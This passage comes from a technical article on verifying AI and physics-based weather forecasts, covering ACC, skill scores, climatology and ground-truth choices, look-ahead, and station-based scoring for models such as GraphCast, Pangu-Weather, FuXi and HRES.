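| Model X | 2.0 | 0.9 | **0.42** | 0.30 |
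| Model Y | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.41 | **0.35** |

Model X does better on pooled errors and model Y does better on averaged skill, even though the forecasts are the same. Averaging local skill scores divides the error at each place by climatology's error there, so an error at the second place, where climatology's error is a quarter as large, counts four times as much as an equal error at the first.

Both calculations are defensible. A pooled score suits someone who cares about degrees of error wherever they occur, while an average of local scores shows how much the forecasts improve on the local climatology in a typical place. Hamill and Juras propose the average of local scores as one remedy for uneven weighting. Gneiting and colleagues sum the errors over the grid before dividing, so their global skill scores rank forecasts in the same order as the errors do.

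Such a reversal can happen only when two models have similar errors overall and each has lower errors in different places. It is most likely for temperature at 2 metres, because HRES had lower errors than GraphCast near the poles and over many land areas in 2018. Temperatures there vary a lot, so averaging local skill scores would give those places less weight and would probably favour GraphCast.

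### The anomaly correlation coefficient

The anomaly correlation coefficient, or ACC, compares the departures from climatology in a forecast map with those in the real one. Meteorologists call these departures anomalies. As ECMWF's older guide explains, correlating the raw values could give misleadingly high results because of the seasons. With forecast *f*, truth *o* and climatology *c*, the anomalies are

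$$f'=f-c \qquad\qquad o'=o-c$$

and WeatherBench 2 uses the formula

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_{i,j}w(i)\,f'_{t,i,j}\,o'_{t,i,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}w(i)\,f'^{\,2}_{t,i,j}\;\sum_{i,j}w(i)\,o'^{\,2}_{t,i,j}}}$$

where *w*(*i*) is the same area weight as in the RMSE. Each forecast map gets a correlation between −1 and 1, and the ACC is the average over all *T* forecasts. For climatology itself the fraction is 0/0, which Rasp and colleagues count as zero.

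ECMWF notes in one of its evaluation reports that the RMSE does not explicitly depend on climatology but the ACC does. The climatology *c* appears in every term of the ACC fraction, so changing it can change which model is ahead on ACC. Suppose the temperature is 12 °C at each of two places of equal area. Model X forecasts 11 °C at both, and model Y forecasts 12 °C at the first and 13 °C at the second.

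| Climatology at the two places | ACC of model X | ACC of model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C and 10 °C | **1.00** | 0.98 |
| 11 °C and 10 °C | 0.89 | **0.99** |

With the first climatology, X has the right pattern, with equal warm anomalies at both places, but they are too weak. If the climatology is 1 °C warmer at the first place, X forecasts no anomaly there and falls behind Y. Y has the lower RMSE in both cases. Real maps have thousands of points, so a small change in the climatology would reverse the ranking only if the models' scores were close.

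Verification methods also differ in the climatology they subtract. For medium-range forecasts, ECMWF's operational verification measures the anomalies of both the forecast and the analysis against a "model climate", built from the model's own forecasts for the last 20 years. It also uses a centred ACC, which removes the area average from each anomaly map before correlating them. ACC values from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same climatology and the same version of the ACC.

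#### What an ACC of 0.6 means

According to the older guide, ECMWF's threshold for a useful forecast, an ACC of 0.6, is an empirical finding about the largest weather patterns. A forecast whose anomalies are as strong as the real ones has the same RMSE as climatology at an ACC of 0.5. If the scorer damps the anomalies by the best possible factor, the forecast beats climatology at any positive ACC.

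| ACC | RMSE relative to climatology, realistic anomalies | RMSE relative to climatology, best damping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Damping all the anomalies on a map by the same factor leaves the ACC unchanged, because the factor cancels, but smoothing away only the unpredictable parts raises it. Averaging an ensemble does this kind of smoothing. In a large, perfect ensemble whose single members have a correlation *ρ* with the real anomalies, the ensemble mean has a correlation of √*ρ*, so when a single member has fallen to 0.36, the mean is still at 0.60.

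According to current ECMWF guidance, the ensemble mean for 500 hPa geopotential had the same anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) at day nine as a single perturbed member at day seven, between July 2023 and June 2024. The ACC of the control forecast typically falls to 0.6 at around day eight or nine, and that of the ensemble mean at around day ten. A learned model that produces smooth forecasts can therefore gain a day or two of "skilful" range over a single physics-based run, partly because its forecasts resemble an ensemble mean.

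The ACC also depends on the weather during the test period. According to ECMWF's older guide, it tends to be low when the flow is close to normal and high during strongly anomalous patterns, such as a stationary high-pressure system that blocks the usual westerly winds. RMSE often behaves the other way round.

### How far ahead each variable is predictable

Gneiting and colleagues tested the models of WeatherBench 2 against a seasonal climatology as well as a pooled one. They converted the benchmark's single-valued climatology, which varies by day and hour, into probabilities in the same way as the model forecasts, and compared the potential CRPS. The conversion makes the test stricter because it also corrects the climatology for a constant cold offset caused by the warming climate and for any uniform flattening of the seasons.

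For sea-level pressure, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES all beat the seasonal climatology through day ten. For 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind speed, their global average skill fell to the level of climatology at about day ten. In maps of GraphCast's skill, the limit of useful forecasts was seven to ten days for temperature and wind, but for pressure it may extend beyond ten days, particularly in the tropics. The other models' maps looked very similar, although their skill generally faded faster.

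Forecasts also had less skill in the tropics than in the middle latitudes at short lead times, but the order appeared to reverse at longer lead times. Gneiting and colleagues note that this broadly fits an earlier finding of a crossover at five to seven days in both learned and physics-based models. Biegert and colleagues found a similar pattern at short lead times in forecasts of extremes. They think the likely reason is that tropical weather varies little, which leaves models less room to improve on climatology. For example, an error of 0.8 °C gives a skill of 0.96 where temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 4 °C, but only 0.36 where the standard deviation is 1 °C.

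Skill measured against the pooled reference cannot show these limits. A forecast's potential CRPS is never higher than that of the pooled climatology from the same test data, because the conversion could always assign the pooled distribution to every day, regardless of the forecast. Skill against that reference is therefore never negative at any lead time. Biegert and colleagues use this kind of reference for their skill scores, so a positive value for temperature at day ten may mean only that the forecast follows the seasonal cycle. Their ranking of the models is unaffected, since they use the same reference for all of them.

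How long learned and physics-based forecasts stay better than climatology matters more than which model ranks higher. GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than HRES for temperature at day ten when both started from the operational analysis, but by then both were close to climatology. An advantage at day three or five is much more useful. These time limits apply to single forecasts, and a full ensemble can remain useful for longer.

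### The claims of skill beyond ten days

In 2023, two Chinese teams reported learned models with skill beyond ten days. Both trained on ERA5, tested on 2018 and defined "skilful" as an ACC above 0.6. *FengWu* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023) reported skilful forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential out to 10.75 days and described this as a first for a learned model. *FuXi* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reported 10.5 days for the same variable and 14.5 days for 2-metre temperature. A later review, *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), credits FengWu-GHR, a finer-grid successor to FengWu, with 11 days.

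FengWu and FuXi are both designed for long lead times. During training, FengWu stores its predictions and reuses them as inputs, so it learns to handle accumulated errors. FuXi consists of three networks, tuned for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15, and the second and third each start from the output of the one before. Training for long lead times tends to produce smoother forecasts, which raises the ACC.

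| Variable | HRES, ACC above 0.6 | FengWu, ACC above 0.6 | FuXi, ACC above 0.6 | Skill against seasonal climatology in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential | 9.25 days | 10.75 days | 10.5 days | not tested |
| 2-metre temperature | 10 days | 11.5 days | 14.5 days | about 7 to 10 days |
| 10-metre wind speed | – | – | – | about 7 to 10 days |
| Sea-level pressure | – | – | – | 10 days or more |

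The HRES figures come from the FuXi paper, and the last column gives the results of Gneiting and colleagues for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES.

The claim for geopotential is credible by its own criteria. FuXi's gain over HRES is 30 hours. Both learned models started from ERA5, which Chen, Han and colleagues concede favours them, but the extra hours of observations in ERA5 probably explain only a small part of the gain.

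The gain over HRES is weak evidence about how learned models compare with physics-based forecasting as a whole, because HRES is a single run. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also compared FuXi with the ENS mean, and FuXi was ahead up to day nine and slightly behind after that. The physics-based ensemble mean therefore probably stayed above 0.6 for about as long as FuXi did. When they turned FuXi into an ensemble and scored it by CRPS, it was comparable to ENS until day nine and worse afterwards for geopotential, pressure and temperature. The FuXi ensemble's spread shrank after day nine, when it should have kept growing, probably because the random noise they had added to the starting states died away.

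The choice of score affected the comparison with the ENS mean too. FuXi had the higher ACC on 68 percent of 240 combinations of variable and lead time, but the lower RMSE on only 54 percent. Chen, Zhong and colleagues suspect that the climatology may have helped FuXi, because it came from ERA5, which they had also used to train the model. Damping may be another reason, because the ENS mean's anomalies weaken as uncertainty grows, which lowers its RMSE but does not raise its ACC.

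#### Why the temperature claims are weaker

The temperature figures are much harder to accept. HRES runs stop at day ten, so its ten-day figure may mark the end of the forecast. In that case its ACC was still above 0.6 when the run ended, and FuXi's apparent gain of 4.5 days is an upper limit. FengWu's ACC stayed above 0.6 for six hours longer than FuXi's on geopotential, but FuXi's stayed above it for three days longer on temperature. If the ACC declines slowly around 0.6, a small difference in its value moves the crossing point by days.

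The climatology may have extended the range as well. Chen, Han and colleagues used ERA5 for 1993 to 2016, averaged by day of the year without separating the hours. On any map, some places are then in daylight and others in darkness, and the difference between day and night counts as part of the anomaly. Models forecast that difference easily. Suppose a forecast has an ACC of 0.5 for the weather itself, with a variance of 9 °C², and reproduces perfectly a day–night pattern with a variance of 3 °C². If its anomalies are realistically strong, the combined ACC is

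$$\frac{0.5\times 9+3}{9+3}=0.625$$

and the forecast passes the threshold although its weather forecast does not.

Chen, Han and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, that an hourly climatology may give a significantly higher ACC than a daily one. Sampling noise could cause this, because any error in the climatology enters both anomalies and makes them more alike. With 24 years of data and no smoothing, however, noise would raise an ACC of 0.50 only to about 0.52 in this example. For temperature over land, the day–night pattern should usually have a larger effect. The 11.5-day range from this calculation is therefore compatible with the seven to ten days that Gneiting and colleagues found with a climatology that varies by hour.

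*FengWu-W2S* (2024) reports that a version of FengWu for lead times of up to six weeks beat both physics-based and other learned models, especially on 2-metre temperature and 500 hPa geopotential. This held whether its developers measured anomalies against the observed climatology or the model's own. But at five to six weeks, the model did worse than climatology in parts of the middle and high latitudes, such as coastal East Asia. Its probability forecasts of whether land temperatures would be below, near or above normal were also generally worse than climatology.

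## Which gridded analysis counts as the truth

Changing the ground truth can reverse the ranking of two models, whereas changing the climatology usually doesn't. Observations don't cover every grid point, so most global comparisons use one of two gridded estimates from ECMWF: ERA5, on which most learned models train, or the operational analysis, from which HRES starts. HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather rank in the same order against either estimate for pressure and wind near the ground, but not for 2-metre temperature.

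### Why ERA5 and the operational analysis disagree

The two analyses both use 4D-Var to blend a short IFS forecast with observations, but they differ in model version, grid, treatment of the sea and time window.

| | ERA5 | Operational analysis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Cycle 41r2, from 2016 | Cycle 50r1 |
| Grid | 31 km | 9 km |
| Sea surface and sea ice | Daily values from outside sources | Adjusted along with the atmosphere during 4D-Var |
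| Observations used after 00 and 12 UTC | Up to 9 hours | Up to 3 hours |

ERA5 uses a fixed model version while ECMWF keeps upgrading its operational system, so the two differ more over time. According to the list of model cycles in Lam and colleagues, the operational model was two to three upgrades ahead of ERA5's in 2018 and seven ahead in 2022. Schloer and colleagues cite the sea surface as a separate source of disagreement between the two.

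Temperature at 2 metres is especially sensitive to such differences because the IFS does not step it forward in time as it does the temperature higher up. The IFS instead interpolates between the lowest model level and the ground, as Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*. The result therefore depends on how each version treats the surface and on the average height of each grid cell. ECMWF's scheme for comparing stations with the model assumes that temperature falls by 4.5 °C per kilometre. At that rate, a 200-metre difference in height between the two grids, which is plausible in mountains, changes the temperature by 0.9 °C.

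The main 4D-Var calculation also leaves 2-metre temperature out. In ERA5, a separate scheme adjusts it every six hours, in three steps:

1. It interpolates the background forecast to each weather station and corrects for the difference in height.
2. It rejects any reading more than 7.5 °C away from the background.
3. It shifts each grid point by a weighted sum of the remaining differences at the 50 nearest stations. The weights depend on distance, height and the assumed typical errors, which are 1.5 °C for the background and 2 °C for a reading.

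With those errors, a single station exactly at a grid point gets a weight of 1.5²/(1.5² + 2²) = 0.36. If it reads 5 °C above the background, the analysis there warms by 1.8 °C. If ten stations close together all read 5 °C above the background, their combined weight is about 0.85 and the analysis warms by about 4.2 °C. This works well when the readings are right, but where stations are few, a handful of bad readings can shift the analysis over a large area.

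Christensen, at Oxford, and her co-authors, three of them from ECMWF, found an error in ERA5 over the Ethiopian Highlands. While studying GraphCast's errors over its first six hours, they saw that on about 7 percent of days the forecast for 06 UTC was up to 5 °C colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 km across. Nothing else in ERA5, such as cloud, rain or the temperature higher up, changed on those days. The cause was a cluster of stations whose readings came from a different time than the background forecast. The 7.5-degree check usually rejected these readings, but when they passed, the analysis jumped. ERA5's uncertainty estimate for Addis Ababa rose on such days but was about half the size of the error.

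The operational analysis has the same fault, so swapping one analysis for the other would not expose it. An accurate forecast for Ethiopia would appear several degrees too cold when scored against either one. GraphCast was trained on these faulty fields but mostly did not reproduce the error, although Christensen and colleagues found a small loss of skill in the region. A learned model can therefore be closer to the real weather than its training data and score worse as a result. The fault is local, but the team also saw many other suspicious patterns in the earlier decades of ERA5.

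*HealDA* (2026) describes a network trained to reproduce ERA5 from observations. Over 2022, its winds and upper-level temperatures were about 50 to 100 percent further from ERA5 than HRES's initial conditions were. Part of that gap is the network's own error, but the comparison suggests that ECMWF's two analyses agree with each other better than analyses from two unrelated systems would. The difference between them may therefore understate how far each is from the real atmosphere.

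### The penalty for a foreign analysis

A forecast that starts from one analysis has a disadvantage when the scorer uses another. The simplest case is a random difference between the analyses that has nothing to do with the forecast's own error. The squared errors then add. If *e* is the forecast's RMSE against its own analysis and *d* is the typical difference between the two analyses, the RMSE against the other one is

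$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{e^2+d^2}$$

With a difference of *d* = 0.5 °C, a forecast with an error of 1.0 °C at day one is scored at 1.12 °C. That 12 percent penalty is as large as many published leads. By day seven the forecast's error has grown to 2.5 °C, and the same difference raises it only to 2.55 °C, a 2 percent penalty that hardly matters.

A lasting bias between the analyses need not fade in this way, because it adds directly to any bias in the forecast instead of adding in squares. If by day seven the forecast is on average 1.0 °C too cold measured against its own analysis, and the other analysis is always 0.5 °C warmer, the forecast is on average 1.5 °C too cold measured against the other analysis.

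| Ground truth | RMSE at day 1 (no bias in the forecast) | RMSE at day 7 (forecast 1.0 °C too cold) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own analysis | 1.00 °C | 2.50 °C |
| Another analysis, random difference of 0.5 °C | 1.12 °C (+12%) | 2.55 °C (+2%) |
| Another analysis, always 0.5 °C warmer | 1.12 °C (+12%) | 2.74 °C (+10%) |
| Another analysis, always 0.5 °C colder | 1.12 °C (+12%) | 2.35 °C (−6%) |

In the last row the foreign analysis makes the forecast look better than its own does, because the two biases partly cancel.

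Rasp and colleagues scored HRES and the ENS mean against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. The gap between the two sets of scores was widest at the start of the forecast and shrank with lead time for most variables. For 2-metre temperature, the gap persisted at longer lead times, and they suspect that a bias between the analyses is the cause.

### Each model against its own analysis

The usual remedy is to score each forecast against the analysis it starts from. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and built a separate ground truth for HRES, HRES-fc0, from step zero of every HRES forecast. For example, they scored the 12-hour forecast from the 06 UTC HRES run against step zero of the 18 UTC run. HRES then has zero error at the start of each forecast, as GraphCast does against ERA5. WeatherBench 2 uses the same approach for temperature, wind and pressure.

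ECMWF's archive also has an official analysis, which includes an additional assimilation step for the surface and so differs slightly from the fields that HRES starts from. ECMWF uses this analysis in its own verification, but Lam and colleagues avoided it because it would have given HRES an error at step zero. According to Rasp and colleagues, the choice matters mostly for surface temperature in the first time steps. Temperature at 2 metres therefore has three candidate ground truths from one centre, and a reader comparing two papers needs to know which one each paper used.

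Scoring each model against a different analysis makes their errors harder to compare. If GraphCast has an error of 1.0 °C against ERA5 and HRES has an error of 1.1 °C against HRES-fc0, the 0.1 °C gap may partly reflect differences between the two analyses.

Where observations are sparse, an analysis shares the faults of the model used to produce it. If that model is 2 °C too warm over a remote part of the ocean, its next forecast will also be too warm there but will score almost perfectly against the analysis. Scoring HRES against its own analysis hides this error, and so does scoring a learned model against ERA5 if the learned model has inherited the same fault from ERA5.

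The other problem is that one target may be harder to predict. HRES forecasts contain more small-scale variation than ERA5, probably because of their finer grid, and small features are the least predictable. Scoring HRES against a target on a 9 km grid may therefore add error that a model scored against the smoother ERA5 avoids. Averaging to WeatherBench 2's 1.5-degree grid should remove much of this difference, but more of it remains on the 0.25-degree grid that Lam and colleagues used.

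Gneiting and colleagues give a rough measure of the difference in difficulty by comparing each learned model started from and scored against ERA5 with the same model started from and scored against the operational analysis. The two skill scores differed by at most 0.018 in 29 of 30 combinations of model, surface variable and lead time. The exception was Pangu-Weather's 2-metre temperature forecast at day one, which scored 0.865 with ERA5 and 0.843 with the operational analysis.

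They take the close match as a sign that both ground truths are adequate. That is fair for most of the combinations, but these skill scores are measured against the weak pooled climatology, which makes forecasts look more alike than their errors are. If climatology's error is about the same for both analyses, Pangu-Weather's error is 13.5 percent of it in one case and 15.7 percent in the other, a 16 percent increase. That difference, for one model with two pairings of starting data and ground truth, is as large as many of the margins by which learned models beat HRES. Part of it probably comes from starting Pangu-Weather on data unlike its training set.

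Using one ground truth and one starting analysis for every model avoids the problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2022, starting two learned ensembles and ENS from operational analyses and scoring all three against HRES-fc0. That target should, if anything, favour ENS, since the IFS produced it.

### Observations from after the start of the forecast

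Even when each model is scored against its own analysis, one can have an unfair advantage in its initial conditions. ERA5 assimilates observations over 12-hour windows and the operational analysis over six-hour windows, so the two can contain different amounts of data from after the forecast's start time, depending on the time of day.

| Forecast start | ERA5 window | Later observations in ERA5 | Later observations in the operational analysis |
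|---|---|---|---|
| 00 UTC | 21–09 UTC | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 06 UTC | 21–09 UTC | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 UTC | 09–21 UTC | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 18 UTC | 09–21 UTC | 3 hours | 3 hours |

This is called look-ahead. An aircraft that reports a stronger jet stream at 08 UTC can change ERA5's estimate for 00 UTC, because 4D-Var fits the starting state to later measurements. A one-day forecast from that state reaches only 15 hours beyond the last observation used to produce it, compared with 21 hours for HRES. Nobody could issue the ERA5-based forecast in practice, because it depends on observations that do not exist yet at the start time.

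For this reason, Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC and scored it only every 12 hours, so that the target also had three hours of look-ahead. A six-hour forecast from 06 UTC would have been scored at 12 UTC, when GraphCast's target contained nine hours of later observations and HRES's contained three, which could have made GraphCast's task harder.

In runs from 00 and 12 UTC, the longer look-ahead gave a gain of up to 5 percent, which was still measurable at long lead times. GraphCast's advantage over HRES at 500 hPa was about 7 to 14 percent, so a test that didn't correct for the look-ahead could have inflated an advantage of that size substantially, but could not have produced all of it.

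The fix left some smaller mismatches. HRES runs from 06 and 18 UTC stop after 3.75 days, so for longer lead times Lam and colleagues had to compare GraphCast's runs from those hours with HRES runs from 00 and 12 UTC. The 00 and 12 UTC HRES runs had somewhat lower errors, by less than 2 percent towards the end of the lead times both sets cover, so the team expected the comparison to favour HRES slightly. In the first 3.5 days, the comparison may favour GraphCast instead. Rasp and colleagues point out that the operational analyses for 06 and 18 UTC come from fewer assimilation cycles than those for 00 and 12 UTC, so HRES starts from a somewhat less refined estimate.

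The timing matters more for temperature than these global percentages show. A model's temperature errors over land can differ a lot with the time of day, and averaging over the globe hides those differences. In western Europe, 06 and 18 UTC fall in the early morning and the evening, so GraphCast's published scores for 2018 include no forecasts for midday or midnight there. Beyond 3.5 days, the HRES scores in the same comparison come only from midday and midnight.

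### ECMWF's test of Pangu-Weather

ECMWF started a learned model, Pangu-Weather, from the same analysis that HRES uses. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) ran it out to ten days in 24-hour steps. They used the model without retraining it, so its training data included no operational analyses. They added several other forecasts to separate the effects of the model, the grid and the starting data.

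| Forecast | Grid | Starting data |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 9 km | Operational analysis |
| IFS at lower resolution | 28 km | Operational analysis |
| Pangu-Weather | 28 km | Operational analysis |
| Pangu-Weather, second run | 28 km | ERA5 |
| ERA5 forecast (IFS of 2016) | about 30 km | ERA5 |

The main tests cover summer 2022 and winter 2022–23, both outside Pangu-Weather's training data. The ground truth was the operational analysis over the northern hemisphere for the upper air, and weather station observations in Europe for 2-metre temperature.

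In the upper air in winter, Pangu-Weather's RMSE matched HRES's beyond about day three and was lower than the ERA5 forecast's. Until roughly day four, Pangu-Weather did better when started from the operational analysis than from ERA5. The paper attributes this to the better quality of the newer analysis. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, since the operational analysis was also the ground truth, and the penalty for starting from a different analysis than the ground truth is largest in those first days. Either way, starting from an analysis it had not trained on did not ruin Pangu-Weather's forecasts.

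The surface results were similar. Measured against the European stations, Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts had an RMSE comparable to that of HRES in both seasons, and the ENS mean had a lower RMSE than both from day four. The team found similar results for 10-metre wind but did not publish those scores. Over the central Arctic, however, Pangu-Weather's errors for sea-level pressure were much larger than those of the IFS by day two.

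Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also checked whether smoothing explained the good RMSE. They used a quantity called "activity", the standard deviation of a forecast's departures from climatology:

$$\text{activity}=\sqrt{\overline{\left[(f-c)-\overline{(f-c)}\right]^2}}$$

Here *f* is the forecast, *c* is the climatology and the bar is an area-weighted average. A smooth forecast has low activity. Pangu-Weather's activity was close to HRES's and did not fall significantly with lead time, while the ENS mean's activity fell steadily. Pangu-Weather's maps lacked small-scale detail, but large weather systems dominate the measure, so losing that detail barely changes it. The result rules out a general flattening of the weather but provides little information about local extremes.

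Pangu-Weather's clearest drawback was a bias that grew almost in proportion to lead time, most strongly for 500 hPa geopotential. This bias kept growing when the team extended the runs, whereas the bias of the physics-based forecasts levelled off. The model's forecasts of summer temperatures in Europe also drifted. As the table of penalties above shows, a forecast's own bias adds to any bias between the analyses. The longer the lead time, the more a drifting model's score can depend on which analysis is offset in the direction of the drift. Statistical post-processing could remove much of the drift.

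Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also compared the day-to-day errors of Pangu-Weather and HRES. For 500 hPa geopotential over Europe at day six, the errors had a correlation of 0.54, and both models produced very poor forecasts for 6 February 2023. The models have very different designs, so they probably share these failures because they start from the same state, or because the weather on those days was hard to predict from any starting state.

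In a smaller test, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data*, started Pangu-Weather from the analyses of the American GFS model and two Chinese models, GRAPES and YHGSM. Pangu-Weather clearly beat the GFS and YHGSM forecasts from the same starting data, but results against GRAPES were mixed. When the team replaced the GFS upper-air analysis over East Asia with ECMWF's, Pangu-Weather's forecasts there improved markedly. The evidence is thin because the test used only three start dates in June 2023. The ground truth was ERA5 throughout, which favours a model trained on ERA5 and may also make starting data look better simply because they resemble ERA5.

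### Retraining on operational analyses

Developers can also adapt a learned model to the operational analysis by fine-tuning it, but the evidence is mixed on whether this is necessary. In WeatherBench 2, Pangu-Weather did about as well when started from operational analyses as from ERA5, without fine-tuning, and Rasp and colleagues concluded that such models can cope with the change of starting data. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns, however, that small mismatches at the start can grow as a model feeds on its own output. Because the gap between ERA5 and the current IFS is growing, results from 2020 are a weak guide to whether fine-tuning is needed now.

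Fine-tuning ties a model's skill to one source of starting data, so Schloer and colleagues built two versions of their model for forecasts several weeks ahead. They trained one on a mixture of ERA5 and operational analyses for daily use. They entered the other, trained on ERA5 alone, in a forecasting competition.

A model fine-tuned on operational analyses also learns their systematic errors, which gives it an advantage when those analyses are the ground truth. HRES already has this advantage, so fine-tuning makes the comparison fairer. But a good score then partly reflects how well the model has learned the errors of one analysis system.

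### Scoring the same forecasts against both

When models start from different analyses, Gneiting and colleagues propose scoring every forecast against each analysis and checking whether the ranking stays the same. They did this in WeatherBench 2 for HRES and the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5. They used the potential CRPS, which scores a single-valued forecast after converting it optimally into a probabilistic one.

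For sea-level pressure and 10-metre wind speed, GraphCast generally ranked first, Pangu-Weather second and HRES third with both ground truths. The order was the same in the test where all three models started from the operational analysis. Because the ranking held in all three set-ups, the choice of analysis is unlikely to explain it.

For 2-metre temperature, the ranking of the forecasts changed with the analysis used as ground truth. The difference between the two analyses must vary over time, for example between day and night, between seasons or from one weather situation to the next, because a constant offset at a grid point does not affect the potential CRPS.

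The team tested whether the differences were more than noise at each of the 29,040 grid points. They used a block permutation test because the errors of neighbouring forecasts resemble each other, so a plain significance test would too easily count differences as significant.

1. Take the 732 differences in score between two models at one grid point, in order of time.
2. Cut the series into blocks. For a lead time of *k* days, each block has 2*k* consecutive forecasts, so that dependent errors mostly stay together.
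3. Give each block a random plus or minus sign and add up the series again. If the two models are equally good, the signs are arbitrary and the new total is as likely as the real one.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the rank of the real total among the random ones, divided by 1,000.

In an invented example with four blocks, the differences are −3, −2, +1 and −4, where negative values favour model A, and they total −8. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, only two give a total of −8 or lower, so *p* is 2/16, or 0.125. Model A did better in three of the four blocks, but the evidence is weak. The real test has more blocks, though the number falls with lead time, from 366 at one day to about 37 at ten days.

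For pressure and wind, the *p*-values supported the order above. For temperature, they supported ranking GraphCast above Pangu-Weather when both started from ERA5. The temperature comparisons with HRES depended on the ground truth, the lead time or both, and the difference was not significant at very many grid points. The models may still differ in skill, since a small advantage spread over the whole globe can be real and still fail the test at most individual points. But the 2020 data are often not enough to tell whether HRES or a learned model was better at forecasting temperature at a single location.

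The team also compared the two versions of each learned model. When scored against ERA5, the versions that started from ERA5 did better, especially for GraphCast's day-one temperature forecasts. Against the operational analysis, neither version had a consistent advantage. There, the mismatch between starting data and target seems to hurt the ERA5-started runs about as much as the extra hours of observations help them.

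Gneiting and colleagues conclude that differences in starting data mask the real differences between the models for temperature. When they started the models from the same analysis, the ranking was clearer, with GraphCast ahead of HRES and HRES ahead of Pangu-Weather. However, GraphCast, unlike Pangu-Weather, had been trained on data from the test year.

Studies of extremes now check their results against more than one ground truth. Biegert and colleagues mainly use ERA5, with the operational analysis as the alternative, and caution that both only approximate the real state of the atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues mainly use HRES-fc0 and report that station observations confirm their results for heat.

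## Scoring against weather stations

ERA5 and the operational analysis both contain short forecasts by ECMWF's own model, so neither is a neutral reference for judging that model. Weather station measurements don't depend on either kind of model, and they record the weather at particular places, which is what most users want to know. Differences between learned and physics-based models are usually smaller against stations than against an analysis. Learned models have matched or beaten physics-based models on temperature. For wind near the ground, physics-based forecasts have several times been slightly more accurate, though post-processing removes much of that advantage.

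### What stations measure, and where

Weather stations are very unevenly spread. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collected readings for 2025 from 11,539 stations. Coverage was densest in the United States and Europe and sparse in deserts, at high latitudes and in parts of Africa and South America. An unweighted average score over such a network mostly reflects forecast skill on land in rich countries, whereas a global gridded score mostly reflects skill over the sea.

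Wind readings also depend on where the instrument stands. Airports mount their anemometers 10 metres up in open ground, which matches what the models forecast, while home weather stations often stand among houses and trees. *Vernier* (2026) reports that HRRR, a regional physics-based model for the United States, had a mean absolute error for wind speed of 1.35 m/s at airports but 2.48 m/s at home stations. A network trained on observations cut the error at home stations to 0.68 m/s, so most of the 2.48 m/s came from a predictable mismatch between model and site. *WIND-Bench* (2026), a dataset of US wind observations, warns that airport statistics alone may understate forecast errors in wooded regions such as the eastern United States.

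Instruments also fail, so researchers filter the readings, often with the help of ERA5. Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023), in *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, kept only readings that passed two levels of checks. The first rejects impossible values, such as winds above 250 knots, and the second rejects inconsistent ones, such as a temperature that jumps too fast. A third check compares neighbouring stations, but it needs a dense network, so they also dropped temperatures more than 20 °C away from ERA5. That limit is wide enough to distort the comparison very little.

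The filter in *RealBench* is more questionable. It divides each temperature reading in degrees Celsius by the ERA5 value and replaces the reading with the ERA5 value if the ratio exceeds 6. A reading of 7 °C where ERA5 has 1 °C would fail, but a reading of 60 °C where ERA5 has 20 °C would pass. Near freezing, the filter can therefore replace good measurements with ERA5 values, which slightly favours models trained on ERA5. For sea-level pressure the limit is a ratio of 9,000, which no plausible fault would reach, so bad readings would pass. They may be one reason why AIFS's one-day pressure error was 2.1 hPa against stations but only 0.6 hPa against the operational analysis.

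Stations are not completely independent of the analyses either. ERA5 adjusts its 2-metre temperature to nearby stations, and ECMWF's operational system now also uses station temperatures in 4D-Var. This hardly matters for a three-day forecast, because the readings used to score it are taken long after the forecast starts. It can matter in the first hours of a forecast from ERA5, because some of the readings used to score it may also have been used to produce its starting state.

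A learned model may also do better at stations whose readings went into its training data. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues tested this with WeatherNext 3, which trains directly on station readings. They withheld a random 5 percent of land stations from training, and the model did only a few percent better at the stations it had trained on than at the withheld ones.

### A point inside a grid box

A station measures one point, but a model value represents the average over a grid box, about 28 km wide at the equator for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Even a perfect forecast of that average would miss the temperature in a frosty valley or the wind on an exposed headland. Meteorologists call the difference between the point value and the box average representativeness error. It adds to the forecast's squared error in the same way as a random difference between two analyses.

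Representativeness error raises the scores of both forecasts, whereas a foreign analysis penalizes only one. Scoring at stations therefore shrinks the relative gap between the forecasts without changing their order. Suppose representativeness error is 2 °C and model Y's error for the box average is 10 percent lower than model X's at every lead time. At day one, if Y's error is 0.9 °C and X's is 1.0 °C, their scores at stations are 2.19 and 2.24 °C, a gap of 2 percent. At day seven, with errors of 2.25 and 2.5 °C, the scores are 3.01 and 3.20 °C, a gap of 6 percent.

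A representativeness error of 2 °C is realistic. Li and colleagues found that ERA5 differed from station readings in 2025 by 2.14 °C for temperature and 1.97 m/s for wind speed. These differences also include ERA5's own errors. For one-day forecasts, AIFS had an RMSE of 2.28 °C at stations, so most of its squared error came from the mismatch and not from the forecast.

*RealBench* contains no physics-based forecast, so it cannot show whether learned or physics-based models are better. It does show how much a gap between models shrinks when the same forecasts are scored against a different ground truth. The table compares the RMSE of AIFS and Pangu-Weather for 2-metre temperature, with both models started from the operational analysis.

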